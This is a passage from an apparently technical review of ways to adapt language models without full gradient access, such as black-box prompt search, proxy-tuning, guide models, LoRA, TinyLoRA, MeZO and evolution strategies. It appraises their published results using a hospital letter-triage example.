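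To search the 500 dimensions, the method uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which keeps a bell-shaped cloud of guesses and reshapes it as results come in. Each round draws 20 candidates:

$$z_i = m + \sigma\, \mathcal{N}(0, C), \quad i = 1, \dots, 20$$

Here $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ is its overall size and $C$ is the covariance matrix, which sets its shape. The user's program sends each candidate to the model with the training texts, computes the loss from the returned scores and ranks the candidates. It then moves $m$ towards the better ones and stretches $C$ along directions that have lowered the loss. After 400 rounds it has made 8,000 calls. The size of $C$ alone would make it impractical to search the soft prompt directly, since $C$ has about 125,000 distinct entries for 500 numbers and 1.3 billion for 51,200.

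Each call is one pass over the whole training batch. With 16 letters of each kind, the model would process 384,000 letters, or about 230 million tokens, over the hospital's 8,000 calls. The provider would also have to build an unusual interface. Sun and colleagues estimate an upload of only 6 kilobytes per call for a sentiment task, but they assume the user sends just the 500 numbers, so the provider would need its own copy of $A$. Sending the full soft prompt would add about 200 kilobytes.

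### A head start from gradients

Sun and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class. The tasks were to classify reviews as positive or negative (SST-2, Yelp), texts by topic (AG's News, DBPedia), and sentence pairs by how the sentences relate (MRPC, SNLI, RTE). The scores are percentages, averaged over three random draws of examples.

| Task | Hand-written prompt | Black-Box Tuning | Black-Box Tuning from a pretrained prompt | Full fine-tuning |
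|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.82 | 89.56 | not used | 85.39 |
| Yelp | 89.65 | 91.50 | not used | 91.82 |
| AG's News | 76.96 | 81.51 | not used | 86.36 |
| DBPedia | 41.33 | 87.80 | not used | 97.98 |
| MRPC | 67.40 | 61.56 | 75.51 | 77.35 |
| SNLI | 31.11 | 46.58 | 83.83 | 54.64 |
| RTE | 51.62 | 52.59 | 77.62 | 58.60 |
| Average | 62.56 | 73.01 | 83.90 | 78.88 |

Starting from random tokens, the method gains ten points on average over a hand-written prompt and finishes six points below full fine-tuning. Almost two thirds of the gain comes from DBPedia, which has 14 classes and where the search could make up to 20,000 calls instead of 8,000. The method barely works on the sentence-pair tasks, and on MRPC it makes the prompt worse.

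The paper's claim to beat full fine-tuning rests on the 83.90 in the table. For the three sentence-pair tasks, the search behind this figure started from a soft prompt that the researchers had already trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs much like those in SNLI. The appendix does not describe that training, but *BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same lead author, counts the prompt among the method's gradient-based parts and concedes that Black-Box Tuning needs it to beat full fine-tuning on such tasks.

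Full fine-tuning learned only from the 16 examples per class, without MNLI training. A fair comparison would fine-tune the model on MNLI first. The SNLI result also suggests that the search contributed little on that task. The score varied by only 0.21 points between draws, as one would expect if the MNLI prompt was already good and the 48 new examples hardly changed it.

The search also outscored gradient training of the same kind of soft prompt, by 83.90 to 74.42 when both started from the MNLI prompt on the sentence-pair tasks. But on SST-2 and Yelp, where neither had a pretrained prompt, gradient training scored 12 and 29 points below the hand-written prompt, which involves no training, so it was an easy baseline to beat. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the few examples. In their separate test with 64 examples per class, however, gradient training learned faster and did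 better on AG's News.

### BBTv2 and larger models

BBTv2 removes the pretrained prompt and inserts 50 trained vectors at every layer of the model instead of only before the input. In RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, these vectors contain 1.2 million numbers in total. Each layer has its own random matrix and its own search over 500 numbers. BBTv2 optimizes the layers' vectors in turn, from the bottom layer up, within the same total of 8,000 calls.

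The new version also sets the size of the random numbers in $A$ more carefully. Each entry of $Az$ is a sum of $d$ products, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma_A \sigma_z$, where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of the entries of $A$ and $z$. Sun and colleagues choose $\sigma_A$ so that this value matches the spread of the model's own embeddings. The original method happened to work for RoBERTa, but with BERT and BART it reached 100% accuracy on the SST-2 training examples with little improvement on new ones.

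BBTv2 averages 79.01 on the seven tasks, against 78.88 for full fine-tuning, 78.01 for LoRA and 71.90 for the original method held to 8,000 calls on every task. The lead over full fine-tuning is far too small to be meaningful, since full fine-tuning alone varied by about six points between draws on RTE. Still, the 79.01 is much better evidence than the 83.90, because no part of the method uses gradients. However, BBTv2 requires a much more demanding interface. A provider would have to let customers insert vectors at every layer and disclose the spread of the activations there, which goes far beyond ordinary black-box access.

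Results on larger models are mixed. BBTv2 matched full fine-tuning on two Chinese tasks with CPM-2, a model with 11 billion weights. But when *CBP-Tuning* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the original Black-Box Tuning to Llama 2 7B, average accuracy across four commonsense datasets fell by 5.98 points. Accuracy rose only on BoolQ, by 9.01 points.

One possible reason is that the random slice often contains no good prompt. In *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning*, Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the random slice with a learned one. The provider uses gradients to find a slice that works for a group of similar tasks, and each customer then searches that slice for a prompt that suits their own task. This method did significantly better than both versions of Black-Box Tuning on classification, judging translations and generating text.

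Zhao and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. The provider trains a small network on data from a field such as medicine, and the network generates a soft prompt for each input. The customer then adjusts 500 numbers with CMA-ES. On medical questions, Llama 2 13B scored 11.97% with no adaptation, 48.73% with the provider's network and 50.40% after the customer's search. The starting score is a poor measure of medical knowledge because it is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably failing to answer in the required form. For each of the three models, the provider's network accounted for more than half of the improvement in both the medical and the financial tests. The hospital could gain something from such a search, but it would depend on a provider that had already trained the network with gradients.

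### Tokens and pixels

Most text interfaces do not accept vectors, so some methods use the model's output probabilities to search over ordinary words. *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-Trained Language Models* describes a method that keeps a table for each position in the prompt, listing how likely it is to choose each token there. It samples prompts from these tables and makes the tokens of the better prompts more likely. The user stores the tables as numbers, so they can change gradually even though the model receives only text.

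Image models avoid this problem because an image is already a grid of numbers that the user can change slightly. *BlackVIP* (2023) adds a faint pattern across the whole input image. A small network on the user's side produces a different pattern for each image, and a gradient-free method trains this network from the model's outputs. *BlackVIP* reports consistent gains over its baselines with few training examples.

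### Proxy-tuning

Probabilities also allow a user to adapt the model's output after the model has computed it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model that they can change and use the effect of that training to correct a large model that they cannot. For each token, they add to the large model's logits the difference between the small model's logits after and before tuning:

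$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned a small model on its 400 letters, and a new letter arrives that a clinician would call urgent. The logits might look like this:

| Token | Large model | Small, tuned | Small, untuned | Corrected logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
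| urgent | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| soon | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| routine | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

On their own, both the large model and the small tuned model would have answered "routine". But tuning raised the small model's logit for "urgent" by 1.5 and lowered its logit for "routine" by 0.5, and adding these changes to the large model's logits is enough to correct its answer. Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, because the two differ by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

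In the main experiment, the large model was the untuned Llama 2 70B, and the small pair was Llama 2 7B with and without Meta's chat training. On average, the correction closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's chat version of it, but the results varied widely by task. On open-ended questions about common misconceptions, the corrected model scored 85.1%, above the chat version's 79.6%. On arithmetic word problems, it rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, closing only about half of the gap to the chat version's 51.8%. Liu and colleagues found that the correction mostly changes words that carry reasoning and style, and has less effect where a sum has only one right result.

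The test closest to the hospital's case used a 7B model fine-tuned on a single task. After training on 7,500 worked arithmetic problems, the small model alone scored 40.6%. The corrected 70B model scored 53.9%, and a 70B model fine-tuned directly on the same problems scored 67.9%. On trivia questions, the corrected model came within half a point of direct fine-tuning. In programming, it was usually no better than the small model alone.

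To write an answer of more than one token with proxy-tuning, the user needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. The user must also be able to add the chosen token to the unfinished answer and have the model continue from there, a feature known as prefilling. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and always began a new answer. They therefore had to use multiple-choice questions, which need only one token. Accuracy on recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for the same questions. The hospital's task also needs only one token, so it could work with an interface this limited, as long as its three labels appeared among the returned tokens.

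The small and large models must also share a vocabulary, or their logits will not correspond to the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining the models' predictions one byte at a time instead of one token at a time. A tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 model, each with about a billion weights, could then steer Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. The result consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model. However, most of these large gains come from base models with no training to follow instructions. Commercial models have usually had that training, so the two-point gain on GPT-3.5 may better indicate what a customer could expect.

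### Guide models

A small trained model, called a guide, can also help a closed model through text alone. The guide reads each problem and writes advice, which the closed model receives along with the problem. An optimised prompt gives the same instructions for every letter, whereas a guide might point out that a particular letter mentions sudden loss of vision in its third paragraph. The user needs the guide's weights but only black-box access to the closed model.

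*ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) trains the guide to write advice that the closed model can follow. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first reads a problem and its solution and writes a strategy. The closed model then tries to solve the problem using that strategy. If it fails, the strong model revises the strategy. The successful strategies become training examples for the guide.

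The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The guide writes several strategies for a problem, the closed model tries each of them, and the guide receives the reward

$$\tilde{R} = I\,\big(R + \beta + \gamma J - \kappa \max(0, -\Delta R)\big)$$

$R$ is the score of the closed model's answer. $I$ is 1 if the strategy has the required format and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is a small bonus for the correct format. $J$ is a rating from another language model, and it drops to zero if the strategy gives away the final answer. The last term is a penalty that applies when the closed model does worse with the strategy than without it, and $\Delta R$ is the change in its score. The constants $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ set the weights of the rating and the penalty. No gradient passes through the closed model, since only its answers enter the reward.

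The guide was Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. The closed model was Claude 3.5 Haiku for school arithmetic (GSM8K) and Claude 3 Haiku for programming (KodCode and HumanEval). The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Set-up | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained guide model, working alone | 73.39 | 47.47 | 71.39 |
| Haiku alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
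| Haiku with three similar solved examples | 75.97 | 75.25 | 68.67 |
| Haiku with untrained guide | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| Haiku with guide after the first stage | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
| Haiku with guide after both stages | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

The full method scores 15 to 23 points higher than Haiku alone and matches or beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. The HumanEval result is especially useful because the guide was trained only on KodCode problems. Solved examples from KodCode raised scores on KodCode but lowered them on HumanEval, while the trained guide raised scores on both.

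On arithmetic, it is harder to tell where the gain comes from. Even before training, the guide alone solved more of these problems than Haiku did. Reinforcement learning may have improved its arithmetic further, so that its "strategies" contained most of the solution, though not the final number. Lingam and colleagues could have checked this by training the same small model to answer the problems itself, but their comparison includes no such model. This explanation is less likely for programming, at least on KodCode, where the untrained guide alone scored 21 points lower than Haiku.

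Both Haiku models are also old and had plenty of room to improve on these tests, so a stronger model might gain much less from a small model's advice. Lingam and colleagues tried only problems that the closed model answers in a single turn. The hospital could first fine-tune the small model to sort the letters on its own, and pay for the closed model only if the two together do better.

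## Changing the weights, with and without gradients

Fine-tuning a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Suppose the hospital picks an open-weight model with 7 billion weights to sort its letters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, so one large GPU can easily run the model. Full fine-tuning with the usual method takes about 112 gigabytes, not counting the activations.

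### One step of full fine-tuning

In a training step, the GPU computes the gradient $g$ for a batch of, say, eight letters with one forward and one backward pass through the model. It has to keep the activations in memory until the backward pass has used them. Eight letters give only a noisy estimate of the right direction, and some weights have much larger gradients than others. Adam, the usual optimiser, therefore keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

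$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old batches lose their influence on the averages, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages in the early steps, when they are still close to their starting value of zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ keeps any weight from moving much further than $\eta$ in one step, however large its gradient.

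| What the GPU holds | Bytes per weight | For 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average gradient $m$, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average squared gradient $v$, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Training keeps a second, higher-precision copy of the weights because each step changes them very little. Near 0.05, neighbouring values in the common 16-bit format are about 0.00024 apart, so a step of 0.00001 would be lost to rounding. Solaiman and colleagues' estimate of eight bytes per weight for Llama 3.1 405B would be enough only if training kept everything in 16 bits and omitted this copy. At 16 bytes per weight, the 26-billion-weight model that the hospital considered would need 416 gigabytes instead of 208.

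Activations add to this memory use. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured total memory use for OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta, on texts of about 400 tokens. Fine-tuning the version with 13 billion weights took 12 times as much memory as running it. An 80-gigabyte GPU could run a model with 30 billion weights, but the largest it could fully fine-tune had 2.7 billion. They did not use gradient checkpointing, a common technique that discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass, so a careful set-up today would need less memory.

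### LoRA

LoRA avoids most of this cost by training far fewer numbers. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, full fine-tuning looks for a change with $mn$ free entries. LoRA freezes $W$ and allows only changes that are the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r is usually small. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. For an input $x$, the adapted layer computes $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$, so $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ turns these into a correction to the output. At rank 8, the correction can depend on only eight features of the input.

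A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is about 0.4% of the number in the full matrix.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

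While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $B$. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training would change neither matrix.

In a model built like Llama 2 7B, rank-8 adapters on all the weight matrices in its 32 layers have about 20 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, they need 0.32 gigabytes. The frozen weights need no gradients, averages or second copy, so total memory falls from 112 gigabytes to about 14.3. The hospital could also round the frozen weights to 4 bits, which shrinks them to 3.5 gigabytes and the total to about 3.8. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, note that such rounding lets people fine-tune models with 32 billion weights on a consumer GPU.

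These totals again leave out activations, and LoRA saves much less of that memory. Its adapters sit throughout the model, so the backward pass must still go through every layer. Malladi and colleagues found that methods that train only a small share of the parameters still used six times as much memory as running the model.

The saving in computation is smaller too. For each matrix, full fine-tuning makes three large multiplications: one for the layer's output, one to pass the gradient back to the layer below, and one for the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last and adds a few thin ones. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), LoRA therefore needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. He et al. write that LoRA increases the arithmetic, which is true of the forward pass but hard to reconcile with this count for training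 as a whole.

After training, the hospital can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ once, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. If the hospital keeps its adapters separate instead, one server can hold a single copy of the model with many adapters, perhaps one for referral letters and another for discharge summaries.

### Soft prompts trained with gradients

Prompt tuning uses gradients but leaves all the weights alone. It puts a soft prompt $P$ before the embeddings of the input, runs the frozen model, and continues the backward pass through all the layers until it reaches $P$:

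$$P \leftarrow P - \eta \nabla_P L$$

With 20 vectors of 4,096 entries, $P$ has 81,920 numbers, not many more than LoRA trains for a single matrix. Black-Box Tuning searches for the same kind of vectors by trial and error, while someone who has the weights can compute the gradient for all 81,920 numbers in one backward pass.

Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, adds trained vectors at every layer. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's value to use. The trained vectors serve as extra keys and values, as if more tokens came before the text. With 20 such positions in a 32-layer model whose keys and values each contain 4,096 numbers, prefix-tuning adds 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096, or about 5.2 million numbers. The files are small even for large models. For a model with 66 billion weights, Malladi and colleagues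 report 12 megabytes for prefix-tuning and 38 for LoRA.

Both methods backpropagate through the whole model, so they need either the weights or a provider that computes gradients for soft prompts. Like LoRA, they reduce optimiser memory but still have to store most of the activations.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Earlier comparisons, including several reviewed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), often found that LoRA performed slightly worse than full fine-tuning. On a small model, it averaged about two points lower across more than 100 tasks. With Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning, and rank 256 matched it in only one of two kinds of training.

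Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in every case. On two datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest, which suggests that they had run out of capacity.

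An adapter should run out of capacity roughly when the training data contains more information than its parameters can store. Earlier work found that networks can store at most about two bits per parameter, and ordinary training text carries about one bit per token. A label that picks one of three categories carries at most 1.6 bits, so the hospital's 400 labels contain no more than 634 bits. A rank-8 adapter with 20 million parameters can store far more than that, so it is much more likely to memorise the letters than to run out of capacity.

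Even with enough capacity, LoRA's results depend on where it is applied and how it is trained. It did clearly worse when Thinking Machines Lab applied it only to the attention matrices, as the original LoRA paper had recommended, even with the same number of trained parameters. In some settings, it also performed less well with large batches than full fine-tuning did. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate will probably put one of them at a disadvantage.

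Thinking Machines has an interest in the result, since days later it opened Tinker, which trains only LoRA adapters. Its supervised experiments also measured loss, not accuracy. The study by Alderete and colleagues is a useful check because it measured accuracy and fixed its main analysis in advance. They trained small models with about 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples and up to 15 random seeds for each version. At conventional learning rates, which were already ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points.

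They then tried six learning rates for each method on an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate any. Each method did best at a quarter of its original rate. Switching to that rate raised LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. In a new test at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which counts as equivalent under the two-point margin they had set beforehand.

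They did not repeat the search for the decoder, the version that generates text, but LoRA caught up there when the training examples included a one-sentence reason after each verdict. Its accuracy rose by 4.0 points, which closed the gap, even though the model still gave its verdict first. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. For the hospital, a sentence from the clinician on why a letter is urgent could help more than switching to full fine-tuning.

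He et al. reached a similar conclusion about learning rates from more than 3,000 experiments. With a well-chosen rate, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the 20 newer variants they tested.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that the two methods produce the same model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared weight matrices before and after training with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

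$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition responds to one direction in the input, $v_i$, and produces output in one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong directions, while LoRA often added new ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a direction $u$ in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. In Llama 2 7B, they found intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks as high as 256. At rank 2,048, an adapter trained on mathematics, like a fully fine-tuned model, had none among its strongest directions.

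Intruder dimensions affect what the model forgets. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength $\sigma$ of these dimensions after training, the model recovered much of what it had lost from pretraining, with little harm to the new task. LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, but it forgot more with some learning rates and values of $\alpha$. It also tended to forget more during training on several tasks in a row, as intruder dimensions accumulated. If the hospital retrains the same adapter for one job after another, it should therefore keep testing it on the old jobs.

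### Thirteen trained parameters

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with TinyLoRA. It takes the strongest directions of each matrix from the singular value decomposition and trains only a few numbers $c_i$ that determine how to recombine them:

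$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = c_1 P_1 + \dots + c_k P_k$$

TinyLoRA adds $\Delta W$ to the original matrix. $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the original matrix's top two directions and their strengths, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix. All the matrices in the model can share the same numbers $c_1, \dots, c_k$, so the whole adapter can have as few as one parameter.

Training a 13-parameter adapter with reinforcement learning (GRPO) raised the share of GSM8K arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions with an adapter of the same size raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the model solved 95% after GRPO and 84% after supervised training. Morris and colleagues also trained adapters with GRPO on harder mathematics problems, and the table gives the percentage solved.

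| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here and 76% in the other experiment, so the famous 15-point gain may owe a lot to how the researchers prompted and scored the model. The harder tests are better evidence. Thirteen parameters achieved about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 achieved 87%. (The figures for no training and full fine-tuning come from an earlier study, so even this comparison is rough.)

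Morris and colleagues explain the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning by the information each provides. At one bit per token, a 100-token worked solution carries about 100 bits, most of them about wording. Supervised training rewards the model for reproducing all of it, because nothing marks which tokens matter for getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit per attempt. Differences in wording between attempts tend to cancel out, while whatever goes with right answers adds up. A tiny adapter can store this small signal but not the details of thousands of solutions.

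This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of information. The supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written itself, so they also differ from reinforcement learning in the source of the text. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would help separate the two effects.

The adapter's size limits what the model can have learned from training. Thirteen 16-bit numbers make 208 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 also takes 16 bits, so the adapter can hold no more information than a thirteen-token prompt. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly all the skill it needed, and training made it use that skill more often. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer, which is known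 to help in mathematics.

It is doubtful how far this extends beyond Qwen models. Llama needed about 500 parameters to reach 85% on GSM8K and barely improved with fewer than five. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained up to four TinyLoRA parameters in base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families and gained at most 1.9 points. Qwen's developers included pretraining data that improves its mathematics, and the model may have been trained on problems much like those in the tests. All these experiments also concern mathematics. The hospital's definition of "urgent" may include local rules that were in no model's training data, and an adapter this small would have little room to store them.

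### Training with forward passes only

Someone who has the weights but too little memory for a backward pass can still train the model. MeZO, the method of Malladi and colleagues, estimates the slope of the loss along one random direction $z$ from two forward passes:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon z) - L(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\, z, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\hat g$$

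The vector $z$ has one random number for every weight, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001, and the loss on a batch of letters is 0.8012 after adding $\epsilon z$ to the weights and 0.7996 after subtracting it. The slope along $z$ is then 0.0016 / 0.002 = 0.8, and MeZO moves every weight by $-0.8\eta$ times its entry in $z$.

Storing the random numbers $z$ would double the memory, so MeZO stores only the seed of the random number generator and regenerates them when needed. Training then takes no more memory than running the model. Anyone with the original weights can rebuild the tuned model from the seed and one slope per step. For 20,000 steps on a model with 66 billion weights, these take up less than 0.1 megabytes.

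With billions of weights, a random direction ought to be almost useless. The earlier estimate that a random step achieves $1/D$ of a gradient step assumed, however, that the loss curves equally in all $D$ directions. Malladi and colleagues show that the slowdown depends instead on the effective rank of the curvature:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{\lVert H \rVert}$$

$H$ describes how the loss curves near the current weights, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the total curvature over all directions, and $\lVert H \rVert$ is the curvature in the steepest one. The effective rank is the ratio $\operatorname{tr}(H) / \lVert H \rVert$. If all $D$ directions curve equally, the effective rank is $D$. If only 100 directions curve equally and the rest are flat, it is 100, however many weights the model has. The MeZO paper assumes that the effective rank is low, because it could not be measured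 for a large model. Consistent with this assumption, MeZO worked only with a suitable prompt, which makes the new task resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

On OPT-13B with 1,000 training examples, MeZO came within one point of full fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks, taking the best of three versions of MeZO for each task. On two of those seven, full fine-tuning did worse than the untrained model, so it was easy to match. On some of the other four, MeZO did much worse than full fine-tuning. For example, it scored 69.6% against 83.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for fine-tuning, though each MeZO step was much faster.

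MeZO does worse with few examples. In *AdaMeZO* (2026), which tests a refinement of the method, MeZO averaged 64.8% with RoBERTa-large on six tasks with 16 examples per class, compared with 73.0% for training with gradients. The gap was widest on sorting questions by topic, where MeZO scored 67.3% and training with gradients scored 85.0%. That task is worryingly similar to what the hospital wants to do, although the hospital has more examples.

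A method that uses only forward passes can use any objective the user can compute. Gradient methods need a smooth loss, but MeZO can work directly on accuracy or on a count of missed urgent letters. In tests by Malladi and colleagues, optimizing such a metric directly improved on the untrained model but did worse than training on the ordinary loss, as in the searches for soft prompts.

### Evolution strategies

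Evolution strategies try many changes to the weights at once and need only a score for each. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion. Each round makes 30 copies of the model with different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ added, lets every copy answer the training problems, and converts its reward to a standardised score $Z_n$, positive for copies that did better than average. The update adds up the noise, weighted by these scores:

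$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Earlier work used 10,000 or more copies on far smaller networks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning losses curve in only a few directions, which would explain why 30 copies are enough. The explanation for MeZO is similar.

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a given result. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, while two reinforcement learning methods reached 53% to 55%. Evolution strategies had the highest accuracy on all seven models they tested.

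In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat Qiu and colleagues' result, using the same code for evolution strategies but another implementation of GRPO. This time GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points, though by 37.6% to 15.2% on Countdown with a small Llama model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. Their set-up differed in other ways too, but a GRPO score almost four times as high suggests that the original comparison had a weak baseline.

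They also found that the model forgot more with evolution strategies than with GRPO. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10% from its best level, while GRPO left it stable. After 500 rounds, the weights had moved about a thousand times as far as with GRPO, which left around 95% of them practically unchanged. One would expect this from adding noise to every weight, since most of the noise has nothing to do with the task. However, the evidence on forgetting comes from one small model and one unrelated test. In a different experiment, which rewarded short answers, Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did.

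### Bayesian optimisation of a few parameters

An adapter with only a handful of parameters can be tuned without taking thousands of small steps. LlMBO, the method of Kulkarni and colleagues, searches for good values of up to four TinyLoRA parameters with Bayesian optimisation, a technique for functions that take a lot of time or computation to evaluate. It loads an adapter with trial values into the model and counts how many of 256 training problems the model solves. From all the counts so far, it fits a statistical model that predicts the success rate for untried values and how uncertain each prediction is. It then draws one plausible version of the success-rate function from this statistical model, tries the values with the highest success rate in that version, and updates the predictions with the new count. The search mostly stays near the best point so far, and widens or narrows depending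 on whether recent trials have improved the result.

With one, two and four parameters, LlMBO matched or slightly exceeded GRPO, leading on MATH-500 by an average of 0.3, 1.3 and 1.0 points across four base models. Nearly all of this lead came from Qwen2.5-7B, where LlMBO gained 10.3 points with four parameters and GRPO gained 6.9. Neither method gained much on the other three models. LlMBO used about 30% of GRPO's training computation, because it only generates answers, while GRPO also has to score them again and run a backward pass. LlMBO needs no more memory than running the model. On a 24-gigabyte GPU, it worked with all four kinds of 7- or 8-billion-weight model tested, while GRPO did not fit for three of them.

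LlMBO's advantage fades at eight parameters, and it falls behind GRPO at 64 and 256. Small adapters also improve performance much less than large ones can. On Qwen2.5-7B, a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters, trained with GRPO, gained 28.5 points on MATH-500, almost three times LlMBO's best gain with four parameters.

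## What a weight change can do that a prompt cannot

TinyLoRA's success with thirteen parameters suggests that training often brings out what a model can already do. A good prompt might bring out the same skills without changing the weights. Several groups have tried to work out mathematically which tasks a model can learn only if its weights change.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

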